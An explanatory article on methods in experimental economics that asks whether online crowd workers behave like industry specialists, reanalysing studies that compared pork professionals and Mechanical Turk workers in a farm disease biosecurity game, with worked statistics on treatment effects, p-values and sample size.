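# Lay online participants and industry specialists in economic experiments: when their behaviour differs

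## What economic experiments measure and who takes part in them

In an economic experiment, researchers give people a simplified decision, pay them according to what they choose, and record the choices. Economists use the method to study bidding, saving, cooperation and risk. For most of the method's history, the participants were university students, who live near the laboratory and accept low pay. But many of the questions concern people in a particular trade, such as how much a pig farmer will spend to keep a disease out of the barns or how a trader reacts to a loss.

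A researcher with a question like that may reach only fifty specialists, meaning people who work or have worked in the industry that the experiment represents. The same researcher can hire a thousand crowd workers within days. Crowd workers are people without experience of the industry who take paid tasks on an internet marketplace. Can they stand in for the specialists?

Few specialists take part in economic experiments. Fréchette (2014), in *Experimental Economics Across Subject Populations*, a review of experiments on participants as varied as pigeons and professional traders, points out that a professional's time is worth more than a student's and that most researchers have no access to professionals. The specialists who have been studied include sportscard dealers, fruit pickers and soccer players, often because an economist happened to know them. Because specialists are scarce, studies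 of them are also hard to repeat. Rerunning an experiment with clearer instructions is easy with students but close to impossible with a group such as wool buyers. Such repeats matter because they can show that participants misunderstood the task. When Charness and colleagues added a simple table of payoffs to the instructions of a wage-and-effort game, the generosity that earlier studies had found between managers and employees dropped substantially, which showed that some of it had come from misunderstanding.

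### What the pay does

Suppose a participant must choose between 40 tokens for certain and a coin flip that yields 100 tokens on heads and nothing on tails. The choice is hypothetical if the tokens are worth nothing. It becomes an incentivised task when the experimenter promises ten cents a token, because the participant is then choosing between $4 and an even chance of $10, and keeps whatever the choice pays.

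The economist Vernon Smith used the term induced value to explain how cash payments give an experimenter some control over what participants value. Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, assumes that people who face a costless choice between two options that differ only in how much money they bring will take the one that brings more. Tokens in an experiment have value only because participants can exchange them for cash, so the experimenter decides what a token is worth to each participant. Smith did not consider this artificial, because shares and banknotes also have value only through the claims they convey.

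Let M(a) be the money that action a earns and let u be the participant's utility, which rises with money. The action with the highest M(a) then also has the highest u(M(a)), so the experimenter doesn't need to know the exact shape of u. Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, lists the further conditions in Smith's theory. Pay has to depend on the choice in a way that the participant understands, which a flat fee for showing up does not. Pay also has to be large enough to outweigh the effort of thinking. Finally, participants should see only their own earnings, so that envy and generosity don't affect their choices.

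In the coin-flip choice, the pay determines only part of people's preferences. It makes everyone prefer 100 tokens to 40, and 40 to none, but it doesn't determine how much risk they will take to get them. The flip is worth $5 on average, but a cautious person will still take the certain $4 if u(4) is greater than ½u(10) + ½u(0), which depends on how sharply u curves. Under a common formula, u(x) = x^(1−r), where a higher r means more aversion to risk, the break-even point is an r of about 0.24. Andersen and colleagues, whose work Fréchette reviews, estimated an average r of 0.63 in a sample drawn to represent Danish adults and 0.79 among students in Copenhagen. Both averages are above the break-even point, so a person with either value of r would take the $4.

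Caution of this kind is a home-grown preference, meaning that participants bring it with them rather than being paid for it by the experiment. Smith allowed for others, such as a dislike of effort, the fun of winning, or concern about what other people earn. Specialists bring more of them from work. In 1985 Burns put nine experienced wool buyers and nine second-year economics students through an auction that resembled the buyers' own market. Prices fell steeply during every session. Seven of the nine buyers reported that they had not noticed, because in real wool sales a price difference within the day may just reflect a difference in quality. The students noticed, bid closer to the theoretical prediction and earned much more. The two groups also had different incentives, since the students were preparing for a graded essay and the buyers were competing to be named best trader, but incentives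 do not easily explain the buyers' account of their own habits.

### Two marketplaces, one of them closed

Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) opened in 2005 as a market for small online jobs. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs*, customers posted tasks, workers picked them from a list, and customers had 30 days to approve the results and pay. Customers could also add a bonus, which was useful to economists because it could pay participants what they had earned in the experiment, while the fixed reward served as a show-up fee. Kauffman (2026), a former MTurk worker, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that more than 500,000 people once had accounts. Kauffman describes colleagues who were caregivers, single parents or people with disabilities, many of whom relied on the site as a full-time job.

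MTurk stopped accepting new customers on 30 July 2026 and, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026), shut down on 30 September 2026. Researchers who want to repeat a study of MTurk workers, such as the one in which they played a farm disease game also given to pork industry professionals, now have to recruit participants elsewhere. If the new result differs, the change of participant pool is one possible reason.

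Researchers can recruit participants through Prolific, a London company founded in 2014 specifically for research. Participants hear of it mostly through friends and social media. They must be adults, verify their identity, and fill in a long profile without knowing which answers a later study will use. The researcher then picks from more than 300 filters, and Prolific offers the study to people who match. Prolific requires a fixed reward of at least $8 an hour and recommends $12. Any payment that depends on choices or luck must be a bonus on top of the fixed reward. Prolific's *What is your pricing?* lists a fee of a third of the rewards for academic customers. A fifteen-minute task for a thousand people at the recommended rate costs $3,000 in rewards and $1,000 in fees, before bonuses.

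Gupta, Rigotti and Wilson (2021) ran the same four games in three places for *The Experimenters' Dilemma*. An observation cost about $3 on MTurk, $4.40 on Prolific and $22 with students in a laboratory. Prolific advises customers that people in well-paid professions usually need a higher reward to take part. It does have such people, so a sample meant to be lay can include specialists. A retired hog farmer, for example, is a specialist in any experiment about hog farming. A researcher who wants lay participants therefore has to ask about their past and present work. Careless reading and answering on these platforms is a separate, serious problem.

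### Laboratory, field and internet

Economists already had a vocabulary for experiments that leave the student laboratory. Harrison and List (2004), in *Field experiments*, proposed six things to look at:

- the participants
- the information they bring to the task
- the goods
- the rules of the task or of trading
- the stakes
- the surroundings

*Types of experiments*, a course text, describes four types of experiment with examples. A conventional laboratory experiment gives students an abstract task. An artefactual field experiment gives an abstract task to people from the market of interest instead, as when Haigh and List had traders from the Chicago Board of Trade play an investment game. The traders were even more averse to short-term losses than students were. A framed field experiment also uses the goods, stakes or information of the real setting. In a natural field experiment, people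 do what they would have done anyway, without knowing that anyone is studying them.

Harrison and List objected to the assumption that laboratory experiments are better controlled than other kinds. An abstract task can reduce control if participants supply their own context, as the wool buyers did. Cooper and colleagues tested the effect of context by having Chinese students and textile managers play a game about production targets, in which a firm that reveals high productivity gets a tougher target. Some sessions used neutral labels, and others used terms such as easy contracts and productive firms. The concrete terms brought the managers closer to the theoretical prediction but made no difference to students playing firms.

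*Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (List, 2026) reduces the scheme to three questions (who takes part, in what environment, and whether they know they are being studied) and treats online experiments as an extension of it. Ideally, a comparison of specialists with crowd workers would change only the people, but this is hard to do. If the specialists play at a trade fair and the crowd workers play at home, the surroundings change too. Pay is even harder to hold constant. Ten dollars means less to an executive than to a student, so equal pay gives the two groups unequal reasons to concentrate. If the executive is paid more to compensate, the two groups no longer face the same task. According to Fréchette, studies of professionals and students have mostly either paid both groups the same or paid the professionals more.

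### Experience of the task, whatever the job title

According to Fréchette, a specialist needs experience relevant to the task. People who bid for building contracts for a living are plainly specialists in an auction for contracts of uncertain cost. Expert chess players, whom economists have recruited to play the centipede game, are a less obvious case. In this game, two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. The sums at stake grow with each turn, but a player who continues earns less than by stopping if the other player then stops at once. A player who wants only money, and expects the same of the opponent, would reason backwards from the last turn and stop immediately.

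Chess, like the centipede game, rewards reasoning backwards, so chess players ought to be good at the game. Palacios-Huerta and Volij found that grandmasters moving first always stopped at the first opportunity. Levitt and colleagues, who also recruited at international tournaments, found that none of their grandmasters ever did. Nobody has reconciled the two results convincingly. Fréchette thinks chess players are professionals mainly at chess, and nobody plays the centipede game outside the laboratory. Nurses in a game about paying for a public good are also outside their profession, because they deliver health care but do not bear its cost.

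A job title matters only where the experiment reproduces a decision that the job involves, and even then experience may not change behaviour. In an auction run by Dyer and colleagues, construction professionals with at least 20 years in the industry fell for the winner's curse, the tendency of the most optimistic bidder to win and lose money, much as students did. Fréchette reviewed 13 studies that gave professionals and students the same task, and in nine the professionals reacted to the forces in the game in similar ways to the students. Where the groups differed, the professionals more often strayed further from theory, usually because they responded to features of their work that the experiment lacked. All 13 studies compared professionals with students, who are a different population from crowd workers.

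### Four ways of behaving alike

Behaving in "similar ways" can mean that two groups have the same average choice, the same spread of choices around that average, the same response when the experimenter changes something, or the same way of arriving at a choice. None of these guarantees the others. In the invented numbers below, each group has five people, and each person decides how much of $10 to spend on protection against a disease.

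| Group | Spending at low risk | Average | Spending at high risk | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 | 5 | 6, 7, 7, 7, 8 | 7 | +2 |
| Scattered crowd workers | 0, 2, 5, 8, 10 | 5 | 0, 2, 5, 8, 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Thrifty crowd workers | 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 2 | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4 | +2 |

At low risk, the scattered group spends the same on average as the specialists. It would still mislead anyone worried about the farm that spends nothing and lets the disease in, and it does not react to risk at all. The thrifty group spends $3 less than the specialists in both situations, a level difference, but its treatment effect, the change in spending caused by the higher risk, is identical to theirs. A government could therefore use the thrifty group to learn whether a warning would raise spending, but not how much farmers spend.

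Another group could spend the same amount as the specialists when the risk is low, but for a different reason. The specialists work out the likely loss, while the others just spend about half of their $10. If everybody had $20 and the likely loss stayed the same, the specialists would still spend about $5, but the others would spend about $10. Groups that make the same choice for different reasons can behave differently when the task changes, so the information people look up and the errors they make matter even when the averages agree.

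These patterns also appear in real data, though the examples with the clearest numbers involve students. Huck and Müller gave a representative population sample and a group of Dutch students the Allais problem, a pair of lottery choices in which many people contradict the standard theory of rational choice. The population sample contradicted the theory about 15 percentage points more often throughout. Yet raising the imaginary prizes from a few euros to millions increased the contradictions by 28.2 points in the population sample and 30.6 points among the students, so the treatment effects were nearly the same despite the difference in levels. Gupta and colleagues found that the treatment effect differed between groups. They varied the temptation to cheat a partner in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither does. Earlier laboratory results implied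 that cooperation would shift by about 14 points. It barely changed among the MTurk and Prolific participants and changed more among the laboratory students.

Differences in how participants make decisions are easier to miss. Palacios-Huerta and Volij had Spanish professional soccer players and students play games in which the best strategy is to be unpredictable. Both groups chose each option about as often as theory prescribes, but only the students' choices formed patterns from one round to the next. Wooders later reanalysed the data and found the students closer to theory in some respects, so the comparison remains unsettled. Errors can also be mistaken for preferences. Von Gaudecker and colleagues found that 34.7% of a general population sample made at least one inconsistent lottery choice, compared with 16 to 18% of students. They also estimated, using a statistical model, that the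 general population was more risk averse. Fréchette suspects that some of this estimated difference may reflect confusion rather than preferences.

Researchers usually judge such gaps by a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference between the groups. A small or noisy sample often produces a high, "non-significant" p-value even when a real difference exists, so a high p-value does not show that the groups are the same.

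In Huck and Müller's study, paying real money instead of imaginary small sums raised contradictions by 4.4 points in the population sample and by 3.1 points among students, and only the first increase was statistically significant. The student result is weak evidence that real money has no effect on students, because the population sample was more than six times as large. When that larger sample was divided into smaller groups by age, education and other characteristics, the effect was no longer significant in 19 of 29 cases. With fifty specialists, a non-significant gap is even weaker evidence that they behave like the comparison group. To claim that two groups behave alike, researchers have to say beforehand how large a difference would matter and then recruit enough people to rule it out.

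## Pork industry professionals and Mechanical Turk workers in a farm disease game

Porcine epidemic diarrhoea virus is a coronavirus that spreads quickly between pig farms and costs the US pork industry an estimated $900 million to $1.8 billion a year. Farmers can lower the risk through biosecurity, which includes vaccines, truck washes, treated feed and rules about who enters a barn and how. Biosecurity costs money, and a farm may stay healthy without it, so how much to spend depends partly on how much risk a farmer will accept.

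Researchers at the University of Vermont turned this decision into a computer game and gave it to 50 people at a pork industry trade show and 50 crowd workers on MTurk. Clark, Merrill and colleagues (2020), in *Using experimental gaming simulations to elicit risk mitigation behavioral strategies*, compared how much protection the two groups bought. Clark, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Emulating Agricultural Disease Management*, compared how much the groups paid for information about neighbouring farms and how they chose between simple lotteries. On average the groups protected their farms about equally, but they differed in how much information they bought and possibly in how they used it.

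### A round of the game

The player runs one pig farm on a map, with about fifty computer-run farms around it. A round represents an outbreak of up to six months and begins with one infected farm. Each month the player can do nothing or spend $1,000 of game money to raise the farm's protection by one level, from none to low, then medium, then high. Full protection takes three months and $3,000. It lasts until the round ends, and the player cannot sell it back.

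At the end of each month the disease may spread. If it reaches the player's farm, the player loses $25,000 and the round ends. A player whose farm stays healthy for all six months earns $15,000, minus the cost of any protection. Each new round starts with a new map and no protection. Each player makes up to 192 monthly decisions over 32 rounds, then exchanges the game money for real dollars.

The chance that an infected farm passes the disease to a healthy one falls with the square of the distance between them. In the version that both groups played, it was 0.15/D² per month at distance D, or 15% at one unit and 3.75% at two. Each level of protection cuts the chance by 25%, so low protection lowers the 3.75% to about 2.8%. Players know the infection rate but must judge the danger to their own farm from the map, and that danger grows as more farms become infected.

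In a quarter of the rounds, the map shows which farms have the disease and how much protection each neighbour has. In the other rounds, grey symbols hide the infections, the neighbours' protection or both. In some of those rounds, players can pay $1,000 or $2,000, depending on the round, to reveal the disease status or the protection of ten neighbours.

A well-protected farm is less likely to catch the disease and pass it on, so its protection also helps its neighbours. A player with careful neighbours may save the $1,000 and rely on their protection instead. Economists call this free-riding, and it becomes a problem for an industry if everybody does it.

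### Scoring protection and working out what it is worth

Clark and colleagues gave each player a protection rating. They counted no protection as 0, low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, and averaged the farm's level over all of the player's monthly decisions:

R = (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ) / n

Here b is the level in a given month and n is the number of decisions. Suppose a player buys no protection for two months, buys low protection in month 3 and moves up to medium in month 5. The rating for that round is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 2)/6 = 1.0. Early purchases raise the rating more than late ones because they count in every month that follows. The most cautious player buys a level in each of the first three months and scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 2.5, so ratings can range from 0 to 2.5.

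A high rating is not necessarily a good one. Whether protection pays depends on how infectious the disease is, and the 2020 paper includes a table of average earnings at two infection rates, 0.08 and 0.3. To produce it, the researchers simulated several hundred rounds at each level of protection and recorded how often the player's farm caught the disease. If p is that probability and k the number of levels bought, the expected payoff is

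(15,000 − 1,000k)(1 − p) − 25,000p

At the higher infection rate, a farm with high protection caught the disease in 19.3% of rounds, so its expected payoff was 12,000 × 0.807 − 25,000 × 0.193, or about $4,860. With no protection, the probability of infection was 41.8% and the player could expect to lose about $1,700. At the lower rate, players had little to gain from protection. The expected payoff with no protection was about $12,200 a round. Low protection raised this by about $150, and high protection lowered it by about $800.

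These payoffs belong to a separate experiment with 1,000 MTurk workers. The pork professionals played a game with a single infection rate of 0.15, and Clark and colleagues did not publish a payoff table for that rate. It is therefore unclear which level of protection was best, and which of the two groups came closer to it.

### Three strategies among a thousand crowd workers

The 1,000 workers in the separate experiment played some rounds at the low infection rate and others at the high one. Clark and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to group players with similar scores and found three strategies. Risk-averse players bought a lot of protection whatever the infection rate, and risk-tolerant players bought little. The remaining 41% or so, whom the researchers called opportunists, behaved like the risk-tolerant players when the rate was low and like the risk-averse ones when it was high.

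Information also affected how much players protected their farms. They protected them more when they could see where the disease was (an average rating of 1.40) than when the map hid it (1.30). They protected them less when they could see how well their neighbours had protected themselves (1.27) than when they could not (1.43). Both differences were highly significant, and the second would be expected if some players were free-riding.

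Opportunists can be identified only when the infection rate changes. Clark and colleagues kept it constant for the pork professionals, partly to shorten the game so that more people would agree to play. The comparison therefore cannot show whether professionals respond to a more infectious disease as crowd workers do. This is a drawback because the laboratory wanted to use the game to test warnings about disease.

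### Similar average protection

In 2018 the researchers rented a booth at the World Pork Expo, the largest trade show in the pork industry, and recruited 50 visitors, who played on tablet computers. The visitors were business owners, production managers, labourers, animal health experts and enthusiasts. The researchers recruited another 50 MTurk workers as the comparison group and assumed that most online participants had no job in farming, since few Americans do.

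Clark and colleagues expected the two groups to behave differently. They reasoned that someone who had lived through an outbreak would feel for the sick animals and remember what the disease had cost. They did not predict which group would buy more protection. They cite a survey by Roe in which farm owners described themselves as more willing to take risks than the general public, but less willing than owners of other businesses.

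The professionals had an average rating of 1.36 and the MTurk workers 1.41. Ratings varied far more within each group than between the groups, with standard deviations of 0.66 and 0.71 respectively. Both groups included people who bought almost nothing and people who bought as much as the game allowed.

The researchers ran two tests. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the groups in the share of people who score below any given rating. That gap was 16 percentage points, or eight people out of 50, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about half the time (p = 0.51). The Mann–Whitney test pairs every professional with every MTurk worker, 2,500 pairs in all, and counts how often the professional has the higher rating. The count was 1,180, close to the 1,250 expected from identical groups (p = 0.63).

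With 50 people per group, these tests can reliably detect only fairly large differences. The roughly 19,000 decisions make each person's rating more precise, but the tests still compare only a hundred people. In the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, *Using Digital Field Experiments To Elicit Risk Mitigation Behavioral Strategies*, Clark, Merrill and colleagues (2019) give two possible reasons for the result: the sample was small, and people from the industry may have been pursuing a variety of goals.

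The two groups also earned similar amounts. Clark and colleagues reported in 2021 that the professionals finished with an average of $163,740 in game money and the MTurk workers with $172,620 (p = 0.29).

### Hiding the neighbours' protection

The 2021 paper also breaks the ratings down by what players could see. Its overall averages, 1.38 and 1.43, are slightly higher than the 2020 averages. The published test results are consistent with each other only if one group had 51 members instead of 50, which may explain the difference.

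| What the player could see | Professionals | MTurk workers | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 1.38 | 1.43 | 0.68 |
| Disease visible | 1.45 | 1.56 | 0.42 |
| Disease hidden | 1.37 | 1.43 | 0.51 |
| Disease hidden unless the player pays | 1.35 | 1.36 | 0.97 |
| Neighbours' protection visible | 1.41 | 1.23 | 0.24 |
| Neighbours' protection hidden | 1.33 | 1.56 | 0.12 |
| Neighbours' protection hidden unless the player pays | 1.39 | 1.46 | 0.66 |

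None of the differences between the groups is significant, and Clark and colleagues concluded that protection was comparable in every condition. But the p-values are for differences in the level of protection within each condition, so they don't show whether the treatments affected the groups differently.

Both groups protected their farms a little more when they could see the infections, by 0.08 among professionals and 0.13 among MTurk workers. But when the map hid neighbours' protection, the MTurk workers' average rose from 1.23 to 1.56, while the professionals' fell from 1.41 to 1.33. The 1,000 workers in the larger experiment also protected more when it was hidden.

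The treatment effects therefore differ by 0.41, which is large on a scale that ends at 2.5. Neither paper tests this difference, but the published standard deviations allow a rough check. If a player's ratings in the two conditions were unrelated, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.20, making the difference just about significant. But people who protect their farms heavily in one condition probably do so in the other too, which would make the standard error smaller and the evidence stronger.

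This comparison warrants caution because it is one of several in the table and stands out only after one looks at all of them. A proper test would need the individual ratings, which Clark and colleagues offer to share. Still, the table is not evidence that the groups respond to information in the same way.

Later work by the laboratory shows that groups with similar averages can respond differently to risk. Liu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of message delivery on cross-cultural biosecurity compliance*, used another game, in which a worker on a pig farm can leave the barn through a slow shower or take a quick emergency exit that may let in disease. All the players were MTurk workers, of whom 1,305 played in English and 287 in Spanish. The English-language players took the shower 69% of the time and the Spanish-language players 71%, which was not a significant difference. But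 when the risk of infection rose from 1% to 25%, shower use rose from 41% to 90% among the English-language players and from 57% to 81% among the Spanish-language players.

The response to neighbours' protection also matters for policy. *Assessing strategic, tactical, and operational decision-making and risk* (Koliba, Merrill and colleagues, 2022) explains that veterinarians, farm owners and industry representatives helped to design the laboratory's games, and that the players' choices feed into a computer model of how disease spreads among hog farms in Iowa, North Carolina and Illinois. The laboratory concludes that telling farmers where the disease is may encourage them to invest in protection, while telling them what their neighbours have done may discourage it. The conclusion about neighbours is based on MTurk workers, and it may not apply to pork professionals if they don't invest less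 when they see that their neighbours are well protected.

### Professionals bought more information

Clark and colleagues correctly predicted that people who knew the industry would spend more to reduce uncertainty. Over the whole game, the average professional spent $8,020 to find out where the disease was and $5,120 to find out how well neighbours had protected themselves. The average MTurk worker spent $6,320 and $2,380, respectively. The table below gives the average number of purchases at each price. The p-values in the last column are twice the published ones, for a reason explained below.

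| Information about ten neighbours | Professionals | MTurk workers | Published p-value | Doubled p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, at $1,000 | 3.10 | 2.12 | 0.049 | 0.097 |
| Disease, at $2,000 | 2.46 | 2.10 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Protection, at $1,000 | 1.84 | 0.90 | 0.0013 | 0.0026 |
| Protection, at $2,000 | 1.64 | 0.74 | 0.059 | 0.12 |

The clearest difference is in purchases of information about neighbours' protection at $1,000, where the professionals bought about twice as much as the Mechanical Turk workers. With four tests, one may look significant by chance, so the researchers adjusted the p-values upwards. The difference for neighbours' protection at $1,000 remained significant (adjusted p = 0.005), but the difference for information about disease at $1,000 did not (adjusted p = 0.078). Clark and colleagues suggested that the disease result needed a larger sample.

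The published p-values also appear to be one-tailed. A one-tailed test considers only differences in the direction that the researchers predicted, which halves the p-value. For purchases of disease information at $2,000, the Mann–Whitney count was 1,330, compared with an expected 1,250 if the groups were identical. The count would typically vary by about 145 through chance alone, so an excess of 80 gives a two-tailed p-value of roughly 0.57, about twice the published 0.2835.

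A one-tailed test is defensible here because the researchers had predicted that professionals would buy more. But they used two-tailed tests for the protection ratings, and if the same test is used here, the evidence on disease information becomes weak. The p-value at $1,000 rises to 0.097, or about 0.16 after adjusting for four tests. The result for neighbours' protection at $1,000 remains significant, with an adjusted p-value of about 0.01.

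For neighbours' protection, the average gap between the professionals and the MTurk workers was nearly the same at both prices. The professionals made 0.94 more purchases at $1,000 and 0.90 more at $2,000. The differences between the groups were no longer significant at $2,000, so Clark and colleagues concluded that price mattered, but these averages do not support that conclusion. The distribution of purchases did change. When each professional is compared with each MTurk worker, the professional bought more in 66% of pairs at $1,000 but only 58% at $2,000, counting ties as half. A few heavy buyers probably account for more of the gap at the higher price, which makes it harder to distinguish from chance.

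The professionals spent $4,440 more on information than the MTurk workers and ended with $8,880 less, so the cost of the extra information accounts for half of the difference in earnings. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the result does not prove that the information was useless, but it suggests that profit in the game was not the only reason for buying it.

### What buyers did with the information

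MTurk workers who bought information tended to buy less protection, although one might expect cautious players to buy both. In rounds where information about neighbours' protection cost $1,000, the 16 workers who bought some had an average protection rating of 1.04, compared with 1.58 for the 34 who bought none. For disease information at the same price, the 26 buyers averaged 1.24 and the 24 others 1.60. Clark and colleagues found no such differences among the professionals.

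The researchers reported both MTurk differences as significant at the 5% level. Recalculating with two-tailed tests gives p-values of about 0.03 for the difference in neighbours' protection and about 0.09 for the difference in disease. A one-tailed test is hard to justify because the researchers had expected buyers to be more cautious, not less.

Among the 30 MTurk workers who bought any disease information, those who bought more tended to have lower protection ratings, with a correlation of −0.46. Among the 36 professionals who bought any, the correlation was 0.01. Only the first correlation is significant, but a direct comparison of the two gives a p-value of about 0.05, so the difference between the groups is only suggestive.

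Clark and colleagues think the MTurk workers may have cared more about their earnings and spent less on protection after paying for information. Another possible explanation is that the MTurk workers used the information they bought and the professionals did not. Information is worth buying only if it can change a decision, and a player who learns that the disease is far away can sensibly skip a month's protection. The data cannot show which explanation is right, because players chose whether to buy information, and those who did may have been less cautious to begin with.

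The result does fit the one for hidden and visible neighbours' protection, which comes from different rounds. MTurk workers protected their farms less when they could see their neighbours' protection and when they had paid to see it, but professionals did not protect theirs less in either case. Perhaps people who work with pigs want to know what their neighbours are doing but would not rely on them.

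### Ten choices between lotteries

After the game, everyone took a standard survey of attitudes to risk by the economists Holt and Laury, which consists of ten choices between a safer lottery and a riskier one. For the professionals, the safer lottery paid $2.00 or $1.60 and the riskier one $3.85 or $0.10. In the first choice, both lotteries had a 10% chance of paying the higher amount. This chance rose by 10 percentage points with each choice, reaching 100% in the last. A computer then picked one of the ten choices at random and paid the participant accordingly.

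A person who cares only about average winnings should choose the safer lottery four times and then switch. In the fourth choice, the safer lottery is worth $1.76 on average and the riskier one $1.60. In the fifth, the safer lottery is worth $1.80 and the riskier one $1.98. Someone who makes more than four safe choices is risk averse. Clark and colleagues used the share of safe choices as a risk score, where 0.4 is risk neutral and higher scores mean more caution.

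The professionals scored 0.522 on average and the MTurk workers 0.518. By this measure, 62% of the professionals and 64% of the MTurk workers were risk averse. The two sets of scores barely differed (Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, p = 0.999).

The two groups' individual answers are much less alike. Somebody who understands the survey should switch from the safer to the riskier lottery only once, because the riskier one becomes steadily more attractive. Of the MTurk workers, 44 switched once and four switched more than once. Among the professionals, 30 switched once and 17 switched more than once, six of them more than three times. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large (p is about 0.003). Eight professionals but only one MTurk worker also chose the safer lottery in the final question, which meant taking a certain $2.00 over a certain $3.85.

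The repeated switching undermines the comparison of averages. Someone ticking boxes at random would choose the safer lottery about five times out of ten and score 0.5, very close to the average of both groups. Careless professionals could therefore have had little effect on their group's average, whatever their real attitude to risk. Clark and colleagues suspect that tiredness explains the professionals' switching, since they were visiting a fair while the MTurk workers had come to do a job. People who do online tasks for a living may also be better at surveys.

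The researchers had expected people who protected their farms heavily to choose the safer lottery more often. They rejected this hypothesis because the correlation was not significant among either the professionals (0.09) or the MTurk workers (0.22). They suggested that people treat risk differently when it is presented as a threat to a farm than when it is an abstract gamble.

A later study makes that conclusion look premature. In *Comparing behavioral risk assessment strategies for quantifying biosecurity compliance*, Clark, Merrill and colleagues (2022) gave the lottery survey and the shower game to a much larger group of MTurk workers. Among the 1,168 whose answers they analysed, the correlation between safe choices and use of the shower was 0.20 and highly significant. The earlier study found almost the same correlation, 0.22, among its 50 MTurk workers, but that sample was too small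 to distinguish it from zero. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people, so the survey is still a poor guide to how any one person will play. But the two kinds of risk-taking are probably related, at least among crowd workers. There is no larger sample of professionals to check, and their inconsistent answers would have obscured a weak correlation.

### The booth, the pay and the enthusiasts

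Clark and colleagues concluded that their findings support using large online samples to identify general trends in attitudes to risk, provided that researchers check the results against people from the industry. This conclusion depends on the comparison having isolated the effect of working in the pork industry, but several other things also differed between the groups.

The professionals played in a booth at a busy trade show, with the researchers present, while the MTurk workers played online. Clark and colleagues point out that being at the show may have put the pork business on the professionals' minds. They think this strengthens the finding of similar protection, because the groups behaved alike despite it. That argument holds only if the setting made the groups behave less alike. If distraction at the trade show made some professionals skip purchases they would have made at home,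 the setting could equally have hidden a difference.

The two groups were also paid at different rates. The professionals received a real dollar for every $12,000 of game money, and the MTurk workers received one for every $23,500. An infection therefore cost a professional $2.08 and an MTurk worker $1.06. The professionals' prizes in the lottery survey were more than three times as large as the MTurk workers'. Pay per minute was closer. The professionals earned an average of $16.11 in 16 minutes, or about $1.01 a minute. The MTurk workers earned $9.93, including a fixed $2.00, in 11 minutes, or about 91 cents a minute.

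The exchange rate applied equally to the costs of information, protection and infection, so it did not change what they cost relative to each other. Higher stakes can still change behaviour. Trinity, Merrill and colleagues (2020) note in *Effects of Social Cues on Biosecurity Compliance in Livestock Facilities* that Holt and Laury found people became more averse to risk when real money was involved. If the higher rate made the professionals more cautious, then at equal pay they might have bought less protection than the MTurk workers. Higher stakes could also have led them to play more carefully and buy more information, in which case the clearest difference in the study would have little to do with their experience in the pork industry.

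The published results for the professionals combine production managers, labourers and enthusiasts. A production manager decides how much to spend on biosecurity, a labourer mostly follows the rules that result, and an enthusiast may do neither, so may not count as a specialist. If a fifth of the group were lay people, any true difference between specialists and crowd workers would look a fifth smaller than it is. The visitors had also volunteered to play a computer game at a fair, and people who do that may not be typical of the industry.

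Differences in pay or setting might change a group's overall level of protection, but it is less obvious why they would make professionals ignore their neighbours' protection when MTurk workers respond to it. This difference is therefore harder to attribute to pay or setting than the similarity of the averages, although it has not been formally tested. The extra purchases of information have stronger statistical support but more competing explanations.

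Later accounts nevertheless emphasized the similarity between the two groups. Pork Business' *Human Behavior Impacts Biosecurity Decisions* reported that producers' strategies were very similar to those of the general public. Trinity and colleagues cited the result to support their study of 108 MTurk workers, who played the shower game alongside a simulated co-worker. They assumed that their findings would carry over to people in the swine industry, but called the players' lack of farm experience the study's main limitation and proposed further studies with livestock producers.

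The later studies of the shower game by Liu and colleagues and by Clark and colleagues also used only MTurk workers. Researchers can recruit larger groups of producers, at least for a questionnaire. In *A latent class analysis of biosecurity attitudes and decision-making strategies*, a study from the same laboratory, Baye, Zia and colleagues (2024) surveyed 422 US swine producers about how they would respond to the threat of African swine fever, and classed 21% as sceptical of biosecurity, 53% as compliant and 26% as ultra-compliant. The producers described their attitudes but did not play a game, and no lay group answered the same questions, so the survey cannot show whether producers and crowd workers differ. If even half as many producers played the farm disease game, researchers could fairly easily find out whether producers really pay less attention than crowd workers to how well their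 neighbours have protected themselves.

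## How many participants are needed to detect a difference

In the farm disease game, the average protection rating was 1.41 for the 50 MTurk workers and 1.36 for the 50 pork professionals, a difference of 0.05. One rating point is one level of protection held for a whole six-month round, so the difference is equivalent to holding one level for about nine extra days. But samples of 50 can have similar averages by chance even when the populations they come from differ.

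The standardised difference, d, divides the gap by the typical spread of individual scores. With the two groups' standard deviations of 0.71 and 0.66, this gives

s = √((0.71² + 0.66²)/2) ≈ 0.685

d = (1.41 − 1.36)/0.685 ≈ 0.07

By a common convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, so 0.07 is tiny. How far it might be from the true difference depends on the standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary if researchers repeated the study with new people:

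SE = √(0.71²/50 + 0.66²/50) ≈ 0.137

The 95% interval is the observed gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −0.22 to 0.32 rating points. The data are therefore consistent with the MTurk workers protecting their farms somewhat less than the professionals, or more, by up to the equivalent of an extra level for almost two months of every round.

### What 50 people per group can detect

A gap is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly that large, about half of all studies would observe a smaller gap and miss it. To give a study 80% statistical power, the usual target, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. In standard deviations, the smallest difference that a study can reliably detect is therefore

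d = 2.80 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. With 50 people in each, this comes to 0.56 standard deviations, or 0.38 rating points. The study of pork professionals could easily have missed anything smaller.

With equal groups, the same formula gives the number of people needed in each, n = 15.7/d².

| True difference (d) | In rating points | Needed per group for 80% power | Power with 50 per group |
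|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 63 | 71% |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 392 | 17% |
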